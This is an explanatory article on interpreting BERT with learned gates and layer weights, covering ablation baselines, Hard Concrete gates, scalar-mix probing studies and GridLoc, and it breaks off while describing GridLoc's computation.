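# Interpreting BERT through gates on its layers, heads and tokens

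## BERT's layers and what a gate does to them

Google researchers released BERT, a neural network for processing text, in 2018. It turns a sentence into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a small classifier on top turns the vectors into an answer, such as whether a film review is positive. The smaller of its two versions has 110 million parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a given review was classified as positive. One way to investigate is to add gates. A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies the output of one part of the network to control how much of it passes on. If setting a gate to 0 doesn't change the answer, the network presumably did not need that part.

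How far to trust that "presumably" depends on what the gate multiplies, what replaces it when the gate closes, and what else could change during training. Researchers have put gates on BERT's layers, weights, attention heads and input tokens for different purposes, so "gated BERT" refers to a family of techniques, not a single model.

### One sentence through the network

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) illustrate the network's training with the sentence "my dog is hairy". BERT first cuts text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words stay whole, while a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes "flight" plus "less". BERT then puts a classification marker, CLS, before the sentence and a separator, SEP, after it, which makes six tokens here. For each token it adds up three learned vectors, one for the word piece, one for its position, and one that tells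 a first sentence from a second when the input is a pair. The resulting vector has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version, and 1,024 in BERT-large.

The six vectors pass through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-base and 24 in BERT-large. Each layer takes in six vectors and outputs six vectors of the same length. A hidden state is the vector that represents one token at the output of one layer, so BERT-base produces 72 hidden states for this sentence. The constant length makes gating easy, because a gate can add hidden states from different layers, or replace one with another vector of the same length, and later layers can still process the result.

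Inside a layer, an attention block comes first. It moves information between tokens, using a mechanism that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the transformer, the architecture BERT belongs to. The block in BERT-base has 12 attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update "hairy", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the keys of all six tokens and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function turns the six scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the six values under those weights:

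Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. The layer joins the 12 outputs and projects them back to 768 numbers. Words on both sides contribute, so "my" can draw on "hairy" as well as the reverse.

A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to 768.

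Around each block runs a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. Layer normalisation then subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In the notation of *Enhanced Transformer Architecture for Natural Language Processing* (2023), with the learned terms spelled out:

LayerNorm(x) = scale × (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + shift

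where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With H for the hidden states that enter, the whole layer is:

M = LayerNorm(H + Attention(H))

H_next = LayerNorm(M + FeedForward(M))

When a gate closes on a head or a feed-forward block, the residual addition still carries the token's vector forward. Replacing a hidden state removes everything the network had gathered at that position up to that layer, except what attention has already copied to other tokens.

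Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. In the main task, 15% of the tokens are picked at random and BERT has to predict the originals. Of these, 80% are replaced with a special mask marker, 10% are replaced with a random word ("my dog is apple") and 10% are left unchanged. Because a picked token can look like an ordinary word, the network has to keep a usable vector for every token. This masking is separate from the masks that gates form, which switch off parts of the network or its input. In a second task, BERT predicts whether one stretch of text actually followed another.

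Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained network to a particular task. To classify sentiment, the programmer adds an output layer that takes as input the last hidden state of the CLS token, a vector of 768 numbers, and continues training all the parameters on labelled reviews. A two-way classifier adds only 1,536 weights, two for each number in the vector. Devlin and colleagues note that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning.

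### Why multiplying by zero does not remove information

A gate z on a hidden state h follows a formula from De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*:

h′ = z·h + (1 − z)·b

The gate passes the hidden state h unchanged at z = 1, replaces it with a baseline vector b at z = 0, and blends the two in between. The simplest baseline is a vector of zeros, which reduces the formula to z·h. De Cao and colleagues object that using plain multiplication means assuming the zero vector carries no information.

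That assumption fails because softmax gives a score of 0 a nonzero weight. Ignoring bias terms, a token whose hidden state is zero has a key of zero, so it scores 0 against any query. If the other five tokens of "my dog is hairy" each score −1, the zeroed token gets 35% of the attention weight. Its value is also zero, so the head's output shrinks accordingly. Leaving the word out of the sentence would not cause this shrinkage.

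A gate close to zero instead removes too little. A vector multiplied by 0.01 still points in the same direction, and later operations can scale it back up. For example, layer normalisation turns both (3, 0, −3) and (0.03, 0, −0.03) into about (1.22, 0, −1.22) before the learned scale and shift. De Cao and colleagues therefore count any non-zero gate as a leak of information.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage done by replacing a component's output. The replacement deletes the component's information about the input, and it may also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting misleading information. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the right next word is "John". They replaced the output of each attention head and feed-forward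 block with zero, its average output, its output on another random input, or an "optimal" constant, chosen by gradient descent to do the least harm. None of these replacements contains information about the sentence being tested, so any harm one does beyond that of the optimal constant must be spoofing. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the average did. Nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing that component was therefore a side effect of the zero, which could be mistaken for evidence of the component's importance.

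De Cao and colleagues use a baseline, b, similar to this constant. They learn b together with the gates, constraining the output to stay near the original.

Setting an output to zero does less harm in some models than in others. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation on the current input. Zeroing removes both, while substituting the average removes only the deviation, so the two methods should agree when the average is near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) silenced small sets of units in several language models and compared the resulting drops in grammatical accuracy. The drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Mistral and three other models with near-zero averages, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero.

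The number of parts that a mask closes seems to matter too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) identified a circuit, the components responsible for a given prediction, and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with values from other inputs. The figure for zeros overstates how well the circuit works alone, because zeroing the rest also removes components that had made the prediction less likely. When the same study replaced the circuit instead, the results of the three methods were within seven percentage points of each other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model and therefore reran its main experiments with averages. These percentages come from other models and may not hold for BERT, though the arithmetic of softmax is the same.

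### Where a gate can sit

Devlin and colleagues tried the mildest form of gating in 2018. They left BERT's parameters fixed, multiplied each layer's hidden state by a learned weight, and fed the sum to a separate network that marked names in news text. This scored 95.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 94.9 for the last layer alone. Others later interpreted such weights as showing which layer holds which kind of linguistic information.

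Gates can also go inside the network. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) multiplies BERT's weights by gates, with one gate per weight, per neuron or per matrix. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) writes the attention block as a sum over heads and puts a gate in front of each head. It also gates the feed-forward block, so the block's output becomes ν·FeedForward(x) + x, where the gate ν does not scale the residual term x. De Cao and colleagues gate the input tokens and, in a variant, the hidden states of a chosen layer.

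| Place | What the gate multiplies | Number of gates in BERT-base for "my dog is hairy" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over layers | A layer's hidden states, before the addition | 12 |
| Weights | One weight, one neuron or one matrix | From 72 to about 42 million |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | The output of the head or block | 144 and 12 |
| Input tokens | The token's input vector | 6 |
| Hidden states | One token's vector at one layer | 6 per layer |

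A mask over input tokens gives the most readable result, since it keeps only a few words of the text. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) call this excerpt a rationale if it is short and the model makes the same prediction from it as from the full text.

### Three choices that decide what a gate value means

Two gates in the same place can measure different things, depending first on whether the rest of the model is frozen. If it is, a closed gate is evidence about the model as it was before gating. If the weights keep training, the model can adapt to the closed gate. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) gated the heads of a translation transformer while continuing to train its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. As more heads closed, some functions moved to the remaining ones, so heads that had tracked only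 word position began to track syntactic relations. The researchers froze the decoder, the half that writes the translation, so that functions could not move there too. Gates trained this way show which heads a model can learn to do without, and there may be many more of these than it could do without before the extra training.

A gate can also hold one value for a whole dataset or take a new value for every input. Saha and colleagues call explanations of a model's overall behaviour global and explanations of a single decision local. The head gates in the translation study are global, because each head's gate has the same value for every sentence. Suppose a head matters a great deal in one sentence out of fifty and not at all in the others. A global gate may well close, because the average loss barely rises, and a researcher would then list the head as dispensable even though some predictions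 depend on it. De Cao and colleagues instead train a small network that computes the gates from the hidden states of each input. This catches the rare case, but it adds a second trained network whose errors enter the explanation.

A gate can be soft, taking any value from 0 to 1, or hard, taking only 0 or 1. Soft gates are easy to train but hard to interpret, because a value of 0.4 might mean that the part matters somewhat, or only that the next operation scales it back up. Hard gates avoid this ambiguity, but gradient descent can't train them directly, because it needs small changes in a parameter to produce small changes in the loss and a hard gate can't change by a small amount. Trying every combination of hard gates is infeasible, since 144 heads allow more than 10⁴³ of them.

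### The Hard Concrete gate

The usual way out comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*. They wanted to penalise a network for the number of its non-zero weights, a count known as the L₀ norm. Unlike the more common penalties on the size of weights, it does not shrink the weights that stay. Their solution makes each gate random. Training adjusts a location parameter a, which shifts the odds between open and closed, while a temperature β, usually 2/3, stays fixed. To draw a gate value:

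1. Draw noise u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / β). The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 but never reaches either end.
3. Stretch the result to the interval from −0.1 to 1.1, by s̄ = 1.2·s − 0.1.
4. Clamp it back: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)). Everything below 0 becomes exactly 0, and everything above 1 becomes exactly 1.

Three draws with a = 0 show the effect.

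| Noise u | After the sigmoid | After the stretch | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.90 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

Without the stretch, the gate would approach 0 but never reach it, which is the leak described above. The noise u does not depend on a, so once u is drawn, the gate is an ordinary function of a and gradients can pass through it. On draws where the clamp holds the gate at a fixed value, the gradient from the task is zero, and learning relies on the other draws and on the penalty.

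The penalty is the expected number of open gates, where "open" means anything other than exactly 0. A gate is open when s̄ is positive, which requires s to exceed 1/12. Working back through the sigmoid, this happens when log u − log(1 − u) is greater than −a − β·log 11. For evenly distributed u, the probability of that is

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(a + β·log 11)

which is smooth in a. Training then minimises the task loss plus λ times the sum of these probabilities over all gates, where λ sets the price of keeping a gate open.

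With a = 0 and β = 2/3, the formula gives a probability of sigmoid(1.599), or about 0.83, that the gate is nonzero. The gate is exactly 0 with probability 0.17, exactly 1 with the same probability by symmetry, and in between the remaining 66% of the time. If all 144 heads of BERT-base started at this setting, the expected number of open heads in the penalty would be about 120. With a = −3, the gate is exactly 0 about 80% of the time and exactly 1 only 1% of the time.

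In the translation study, almost every gate ended up either nearly always closed or nearly always open, even though the penalty only pushes gates to close. The experimenters attribute this to the noise, which keeps the network from relying on intermediate gate values.

Papers differ in how they turn a trained gate into a reported number, so the same gate can have different values in different papers. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and clamp 1.2·sigmoid(a) − 0.1, which gives 0.5 for a gate with a = 0. De Cao and colleagues report the probability that the gate is not zero, which is 0.83 with the same settings.

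### Encoded or used, faithful or plausible

A probe is a small classifier trained on a frozen model's hidden states. If a probe can reliably predict each word's part of speech from BERT's hidden states, labeling "dog" as a noun, for example, then those states encode part of speech. This does not show that a sentiment classifier built on BERT uses that information. To find out, one would have to remove the part-of-speech information and see whether the sentiment labels change. Prasanna and colleagues quote a warning about this from Tenney and colleagues, who had probed BERT themselves: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used".

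Some gates show what BERT encodes and others show what it uses, and a gate's position in the network does not determine which. A weighted sum over layers that feeds a probe can only show what is encoded, because BERT's output never passes through it. Cao and colleagues place their gates deep inside the network, but they train them to do well at a linguistic task such as part-of-speech tagging, so these gates also show what is encoded. De Cao and colleagues train their gates to keep the model's output the same, so those gates give evidence about what the model uses.

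An explanation can also be convincing and wrong. Suppose a sentiment model has learned that films from one studio get bad reviews, and it is given a review that names the studio and calls the plot dull. An explanation that highlights "dull" is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. But if the model relied on the studio's name, only an explanation that highlights the name is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. De Cao and colleagues conclude that agreement with human annotators cannot establish faithfulness. They want their method to expose defects, which tend to occur where a model does not behave as a person would, so scoring explanations by human agreement would give low scores to the most useful ones.

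### Gates built for accuracy

Many gated versions of BERT were never meant to explain anything. Peinelt, Rei and Liakata (2021), in *GiBERT*, wanted BERT to judge better whether two texts mean the same thing, and fed it word embeddings, older-style vectors with one fixed entry per word. The most successful set came from a procedure that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. A small trained layer converts the embeddings into a matrix P of BERT's own width, and the model adds it to the hidden states at a chosen layer:

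H′ = H + g ⊙ P

Here g is a list of 768 gates, one per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The entries of P range from −1 to 1, while those of BERT's hidden states usually lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so adding P without gates could overwhelm what BERT had learned. All the gates start at zero, so fine-tuning begins from ordinary BERT and adds the new information gradually.

Average F1 over five datasets rose modestly, from .645 to .668, with the clearest gains on pairs that contain synonyms. On development data, the gated version scored at least as well as an ungated one on every dataset, and better on nearly all.

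The learned values of g would be hard to read as a list of the dimensions in which BERT lacked knowledge of synonyms. Nothing confines g to the range from 0 to 1, and a small gate on a large entry of P has the same effect as a large gate on a small one. The whole of BERT also trains along with the gates, so later layers can amplify or cancel whatever the gates let in. Peinelt and colleagues suggest that the model can ignore unhelpful features by leaving their gates at zero, but their main analysis compares scores and does not examine the learned values. Before g could count as an explanation, someone would have to close individual gates in the trained model and measure how far the scores fall, then repeat the training from other random seeds to see whether gates open on the same dimensions.

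## Learned weights over BERT's layers

A probe that reads only BERT's last layer may miss information that earlier layers held and later ones discarded. One remedy is to give each layer a learned weight, or gate, and train the gates together with a probe that reads the weighted sum of all layers. In 2018 researchers used such sums to raise accuracy. In 2019 others began using the trained gates to infer where BERT stores each kind of information. A weakness of this method is that quite different sets of weights can produce the same predictions.

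### The scalar mix

The technique comes from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained ELMo to predict each word from the words before it and, separately, from the words after it. ELMo has two layers above the input, so every token has three vectors. Another model, trained for a task such as question answering, reads their weighted sum, now usually called a scalar mix because each layer gets a single number:

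m = γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L), with s = softmax(a)

Here h₀ is the token's input vector and h₁ to h_L are its hidden states at the layers above. Training adjusts one number a per layer, and the softmax turns these numbers into the mixing weights. With a = (0, 0.69, 1.61), for example, the exponentials are about 1, 2 and 5, and the weights are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. Since the weights always sum to 1, a layer's weight can fall simply because another layer's weight rose.

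The factor γ scales the whole sum without changing the shares, and is included to help training. When Peters and colleagues used only the top layer and left out γ, one task model failed to train at all and another did worse than it had without ELMo.

They also compared learned weights with a plain average of the layers, which they obtained by adding a strong penalty that pulls the weights towards equality.

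| Task | Top layer only | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic roles (who did what to whom) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Learning the weights, rather than setting them equal, added only 0.2 points on each task. Such a small gain is a reason for caution in interpreting the weights, because it suggests that training only weakly constrains which weights the model learns.

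### From ELMo to BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied the scalar mix to BERT-base and BERT-large in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They froze BERT, so training could change only γ, the mixing weights and the probe. The input vector counts as layer 0, which gives 13 weights in BERT-base and 25 in BERT-large. These gates are global because each task uses the same weights for every sentence.

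The eight tasks come from a test suite introduced in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). The probe receives the model's vectors for one or two marked stretches of text and predicts a label. It does not receive the rest of the sentence, so any information about context must come from those vectors. The sentence "Mary put the book in a box because she liked it" can illustrate all eight tasks.

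| Task | Example of what the probe has to predict |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "put" is a verb |
| Constituents | "in a box" is a prepositional phrase |
| Dependencies | "book" is the object of "put" |
| Entities | "Mary" is a person |
| Semantic roles | "the book" is the thing that someone put somewhere |
| Coreference | "she" and "Mary" are the same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | Mary acted on purpose |
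| Relations | the book is the content and the box its container |

Tenney and colleagues summarised each task's weights by their centre of gravity, the average layer number under those weights:

E_s = 0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + L·s_L

Their second measure, cumulative scoring, requires many probes per task. The first probe reads layer 0 only, the next mixes layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full stack. The gain from layer ℓ is the difference between two neighbouring probes, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

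Δ_ℓ = Score(layers 0 to ℓ) − Score(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

E_Δ = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

Suppose the score is 80 with layer 0 alone, 88 after adding layer 1, 90 after adding layer 2 and still 90 after adding layer 3. The gains are 8, 2 and 0, so the expected layer is (8 + 4 + 0)/10 = 1.2. A probe that uses all four layers might still put most of its weight on layer 3 if that layer holds the same information in a form that is easier to extract.

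Mixing weights, which are fitted on the training data, show which layers a probe draws on when all of them are available. Cumulative scores, measured on held-out data, show how many layers a probe needs, counting from the bottom, before adding more stops helping. In BERT-large, the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, but most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7. This is probably because the early layers are enough for the easy examples, which make up most of any test set, while the hard ones need later layers.

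*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* drew the most interest for its order of tasks: parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. The title refers to older language software, which often ran separate modules in roughly this order, each working on the output of the one before. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) point out in *A Matter of Framing* that the other two tasks, proto-roles and relations, did not follow the pattern. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, later ran statistical tests on the published results and judged the evidence for the order inconclusive.

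### Decisions that change between layers

An average over thousands of sentences could hide a lot of variation, so Tenney and colleagues also followed single sentences through BERT's layers. They recorded what each probe from the cumulative scoring series predicted for the same words.

One sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". Probes limited to the lowest layers labelled "toronto" as a place. By layers 2 to 3, the semantic-role probes labelled it as the thing being smoked. Between layers 3 and 7, the entity label changed to an organisation, which is correct because "toronto" here means a sports team. The semantic role was therefore settled before the entity type, although semantic-role labelling is supposedly the later task.

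Another sentence began "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The early probes tagged "today" as a common noun and a date. Between layers 3 and 5 the part of speech changed to a proper noun, as if "China Today" were the name of a broadcaster, and the entity label changed to an organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role probes began to label "china today" as the one doing the blacking out only in layers 6 to 9. In this case the changes did follow the order of the steps in the old software.

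Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT often revises low-level decisions in light of higher-level information. Their examples fit that reading, but each layer's prediction comes from a separately trained probing classifier. A label can therefore change between layers 3 and 4 because BERT computed something new or because the second classifier drew its boundary elsewhere. For a word on the borderline between two labels, a small difference in training could be enough to change the prediction. Retraining the classifiers with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

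### The same experiment in Dutch

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the experiment on BERTje, a BERT trained on Dutch, and on multilingual BERT, Google's version for 104 languages. They used six Dutch datasets for four tasks: parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference.

The tasks appeared in roughly the same order as in English, though De Vries and colleagues describe the English order slightly differently, with entities before dependencies. The weights in both models rose to a peak somewhere in layers 5 to 9 and then fell. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers have to represent individual word pieces again, because pretraining rewards BERT for recovering the original tokens, and that some general information is lost in the process.

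Multilingual BERT always peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje. Except in the coreference task, BERTje's probes put more weight on layer 0, where a token's vector does not yet depend on the sentence. This makes sense because 104 languages share multilingual BERT's vocabulary. A word piece may mean one thing in Dutch and another in Spanish, so its input vector carries less information about its meaning.

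De Vries and colleagues warn that training tunes the weights only on the training data, so they may not show how important each layer is for new text. The cumulative scores come from probes that each read one more layer than the last. Each probe has all the information the previous one had, so the score should never fall, but on test data it sometimes did. The probe probably overfit, using the extra layer to fit chance patterns in the training data. Training can give a layer more weight for the same reason.

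Negative gains also distort the expected layer. If the score rises from 80 to 90 with layer 1 and falls to 89 with layer 2, the formula gives (10 − 2)/9, or about 0.89, which is lower than either layer in the average.

For parts of speech, de Vries and colleagues also trained a separate probe on each of the 13 layers of each model. All 26 probes tagged the same 85% of test words correctly, so the differences between layers came from the remaining 1,720 words. Scores for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners rose over about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept rising for more layers than those for nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers. A single curve for all parts of speech averages over these differences. An error on a single word could also disappear and return at a later layer. BERTje's probes mistook the Dutch conjunction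 "maar" ("but") for an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10, but not at layers 6 to 9.

The curves did look much alike for two datasets that label parts of speech and dependencies in the same way but use different text, one Wikipedia articles and the other news. Kuznetsov and Gurevych instead kept the text the same and changed the labels. They probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles under several labelling schemes, which on their English data ranged from 5 labels to 189, and found that the choice of scheme affected the layer weights. They also learned separate layer weights for each of the two words in a pair, such as "saw" and "I" in "I saw a cat", and the two sets could differ substantially. The layers where a probe finds semantic roles therefore depend on both the labelling scheme and the word being probed.

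### A mix built into the model

Kodge and Roy (2021), in *BERMo*, used the same formula for a different purpose. They made the scalar mix part of BERT and fine-tuned the two together, so the final prediction draws directly on all 13 levels. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.67 points on five tests of sentence meaning, such as identifying the tense of the main verb. Results on ordinary benchmarks were mixed, with small gains on two and small losses on two others.

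The clearest benefit appeared when Kodge and Roy removed 90% of the weights from a sentiment classifier. Ordinary BERT failed to train with 8 of 10 random seeds, while the modified version trained with all 10 and reached accuracies of 86 to 88%. They credit the direct connections, which let the training signal reach early layers without passing through all the later ones. The mixing weights in such a model are weak evidence about pretrained BERT, because the layers changed while the model was learning those mixing weights.

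### Different weights, same predictions

In a frozen model with only three layers, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the mixing weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have a centre of gravity of 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3. The weights (0.35, 0, 0.65) have the same centre, 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, even though layer 1, the layer nearest the centre, has no weight. (A softmax weight can't reach zero, but it can come arbitrarily close.) De Vries and colleagues note that in real curves, too, the centre of gravity matches the peak only when the weights are distributed roughly like a bell curve.

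Printing all the weights instead of their centre would solve this problem, but different sets of weights can still produce the same vector. Suppose layer 1's vector lies exactly halfway between those of layers 0 and 2. Then 0.3 of layer 1 equals 0.15 of layer 0 plus 0.15 of layer 2, so the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.35, 0, 0.65) give the probe the same vector. The probe makes the same predictions with either set, so no amount of data could show which is right.

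Something close to this is likely in BERT, since each block adds its output to the vector it received, and neighbouring layers may therefore differ only a little. Moving a share d of the weight from layer j to layer k changes the mixed vector by

γ · d · (h_k − h_j)

If the vectors from two neighbouring layers differ by 5% of their length, moving 0.3 of the weight from one layer to the other changes the weighted mix by only 1.5% of that length, ignoring the scale factor γ. Predictions would rarely change, but a tall bar in the published chart would move to the adjacent layer.

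The centre of gravity can move much further when the layers are exact copies. If layers 1 and 2 are identical, for example, the weights (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.8) give the same predictions, but their centres of gravity are 0.8 and 1.6.

Repeating the training may not reveal the problem. Two identical layers that start with equal weights receive identical updates at every step, so they finish with equal weights in every run. This even split only reflects the starting point, however consistently it recurs. De Vries and colleagues noted that their weights formed smooth curves even though the probe had no information about the order of the layers, and took this as a sign that BERT adds and removes useful information gradually. They may well be right, but weights on similar vectors receive similar updates, so some smoothness would appear anyway.

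### Long vectors need less weight

A layer's contribution to the mix is its weight times its vector, so the learned weight also depends on the vector's length. Suppose two layers have vectors of equal length and a weight of 0.5 each. Dividing every vector of the first layer by ten removes no information, but to give the probe the same sum as before, the first layer's weight has to rise to 0.91 and the second's has to fall to 0.09, with γ adjusting the overall scale. Someone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the first layer had become ten times as important as the second.

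This has misled people. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with XLNet, a related model that learns to predict words in shuffled order. An earlier study had found a large mixing weight on XLNet's layer 0 in a coreference task and concluded that the probe relied heavily on that layer. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the vectors of 500 tokens and found that they were far shorter at layer 0 than at XLNet's other layers, so the large weight may only have compensated for their length. BERT's vectors stay nearly the same length across layers, so its published weights are less affected, though Fayyaz and colleagues caution that even small differences could affect the conclusions.

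They therefore probed each layer separately and measured compression. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels if every label is treated as equally likely, divided by the number needed if the recipient already has the hidden states. Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples take few bits to transmit, so compression is higher when information is easy to extract, and a probe can less easily score well by learning the task itself. On dependencies, BERT's compression rose from 6.0 at layer 0 to 15.3 at layer 8, then fell to 11.1 at the last layer. XLNet's layer 0 scored 5.0, the lowest of its 13 levels.

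An easier fix is to bring all the vectors to a common scale before mixing them, as Kodge and Roy did in their model. This removes the effect of vector length but doesn't make the weights a measure of each layer's usefulness. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) tested this on speech-processing networks. After normalising every layer, the researchers compared how the layers ranked by weight with how they ranked by performance when used alone. The weights tracked performance on only one task, and the study recommends testing layers one at a time.

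The mismatch can occur even when all the vectors are equally long. Three near copies of the best layer may share its weight, so that each looks mediocre. A layer that does badly alone may get a large weight because it supplies information the others lack. Testing layers separately deals with the first case but misses the second. To detect the second, a researcher can remove a layer from the mix, retrain the probe and see how far the score falls. If it does not fall, the other layers contained the same information, even if the removed layer had a large weight.

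## Learned weights over layers and token positions in GridLoc

By 2022 many researchers described BERT as having surface information, such as sentence length, in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues re-examined the two 2019 studies behind this description and found that their data clearly supported only the separation of surface information from syntax and meaning. They then built GridLoc, a probe whose gates on layers and tokens take new values for every sentence. The layer gates were unstable, but the token gates mostly gave high weight to words that a linguist might have picked for the same task.

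### Testing the published layer order

One of the two studies is *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019) by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah. They trained a separate probe on each layer for each of the ten tests in SentEval, a suite for evaluating sentence vectors. Niu and colleagues list the layer whose probe did best on each test.

| Level | What the probe predicts | Best layer |
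|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 |
| Surface | Which word from a fixed list occurs | 4 |
| Syntax | Depth of the syntax tree | 6 |
| Syntax | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 |
| Syntax | Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 9 |
| Meaning | Tense of the main verb | 9 |
| Meaning | Number of the subject | 6 |
| Meaning | Number of the object | 7 |
| Meaning | Whether a noun or verb is out of place | 12 |
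| Meaning | Whether two joined clauses are in reverse order | 9 |

The surface tasks peak at the lowest layers, but the syntactic tasks peak at layers 6 to 9, and so do four of the five semantic ones. Of the 15 possible pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight and a lower layer in three, with four ties. Kendall's τ summarizes such comparisons as a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means no tendency either way. It is 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the surface tasks. When Niu and colleagues assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment with the best combined accuracy, the value without the surface tasks fell to 0.049. The peaks are also shallow, since accuracy on tense differs by only 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11.

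One of the paper's reviewers objected that tense and number belong to grammar, and Niu and colleagues agreed. The objection matters more than they acknowledge. If the three tense and number tasks move to the syntactic group, neither of the two remaining semantic tasks peaks below any syntactic one, and τ for the eight tasks rises from 0.269 to about 0.60. Two tasks are too few to support the claim about meaning, but the conclusion evidently depends on which tasks count as semantic.

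The other study is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. Niu and colleagues correlated its two summary measures, the centre of gravity and the expected layer, with the tasks' order in the pipeline. The centre of gravity gave r = 0.319 (p = 0.44), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear 44% of the time if there were no real relationship. The expected layer gave r = 0.933 (p = 0.0005). Nearly all the support for the pipeline therefore comes from the expected layer, an average that Niu and colleagues consider meaningless.

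They object that layer numbers are only ranks. Layer 8 comes after layer 4, but it need not be twice as far along in the processing, and an average treats it as if it were. The average also rises when gains are merely more spread out. If a task in BERT-large has all its gains divided equally among layers 1 to 4, its expected layer is 2.5. If a second task has half its gains divided equally among those four layers and the other half spread evenly over layers 5 to 24, its expected layer is 8.5. Yet in the second task, each of the bottom four layers adds five times as much as any higher layer, including those around layer 8.

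The published gains roughly fit this pattern. They peak within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. A measure of how far the gains depart from an even spread correlates with the pipeline order at r = −0.869, almost as strongly as the expected layer does.

Niu and colleagues also tried a measure that uses only ranks, correlating the size of each layer's gain with its depth. Gains shrank with depth for all eight tasks, most steeply for parts of speech and least for relations. These correlations still followed the pipeline order (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), so averaging does not fully explain the trend. However, Pearson's r, which they used for this comparison, treats positions in the pipeline as evenly spaced numbers. They conclude that the data fit a second description equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel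 through all the layers and the semantic information is spread most evenly.

### How GridLoc assigns its weights

The scalar mix applies the same layer weights to every sentence. If half the sentences are best read at layer 3 and the other half at layer 9, the fixed weights will favour both layers, and no one can tell from them that any single sentence needs only one. GridLoc instead computes its weights afresh for each sentence, in four steps:

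1. A recurrent network, which reads vectors one after another and keeps a running summary, goes through the hidden states of one layer. It produces a score per token, and a softmax turns the scores into token weights.
2. The probe adds up that layer's hidden states under these weights, which leaves one vector per layer.
3. A second softmax scores the layer vectors against each other and produces the layer weights for this sentence.
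4. The probe adds up the layer vectors under the layer weights, and a small classifier predicts the label from the result.

With H_ℓ for the hidden states of layer ℓ, v_ℓ for that layer's vector and m for the final sum, the computation is:

t_ℓ = softmax(w_token · RNN(H_ℓ)), v_ℓ = t_ℓ · H_ℓ

s = softmax(w_layer · v), m = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_Lv_L

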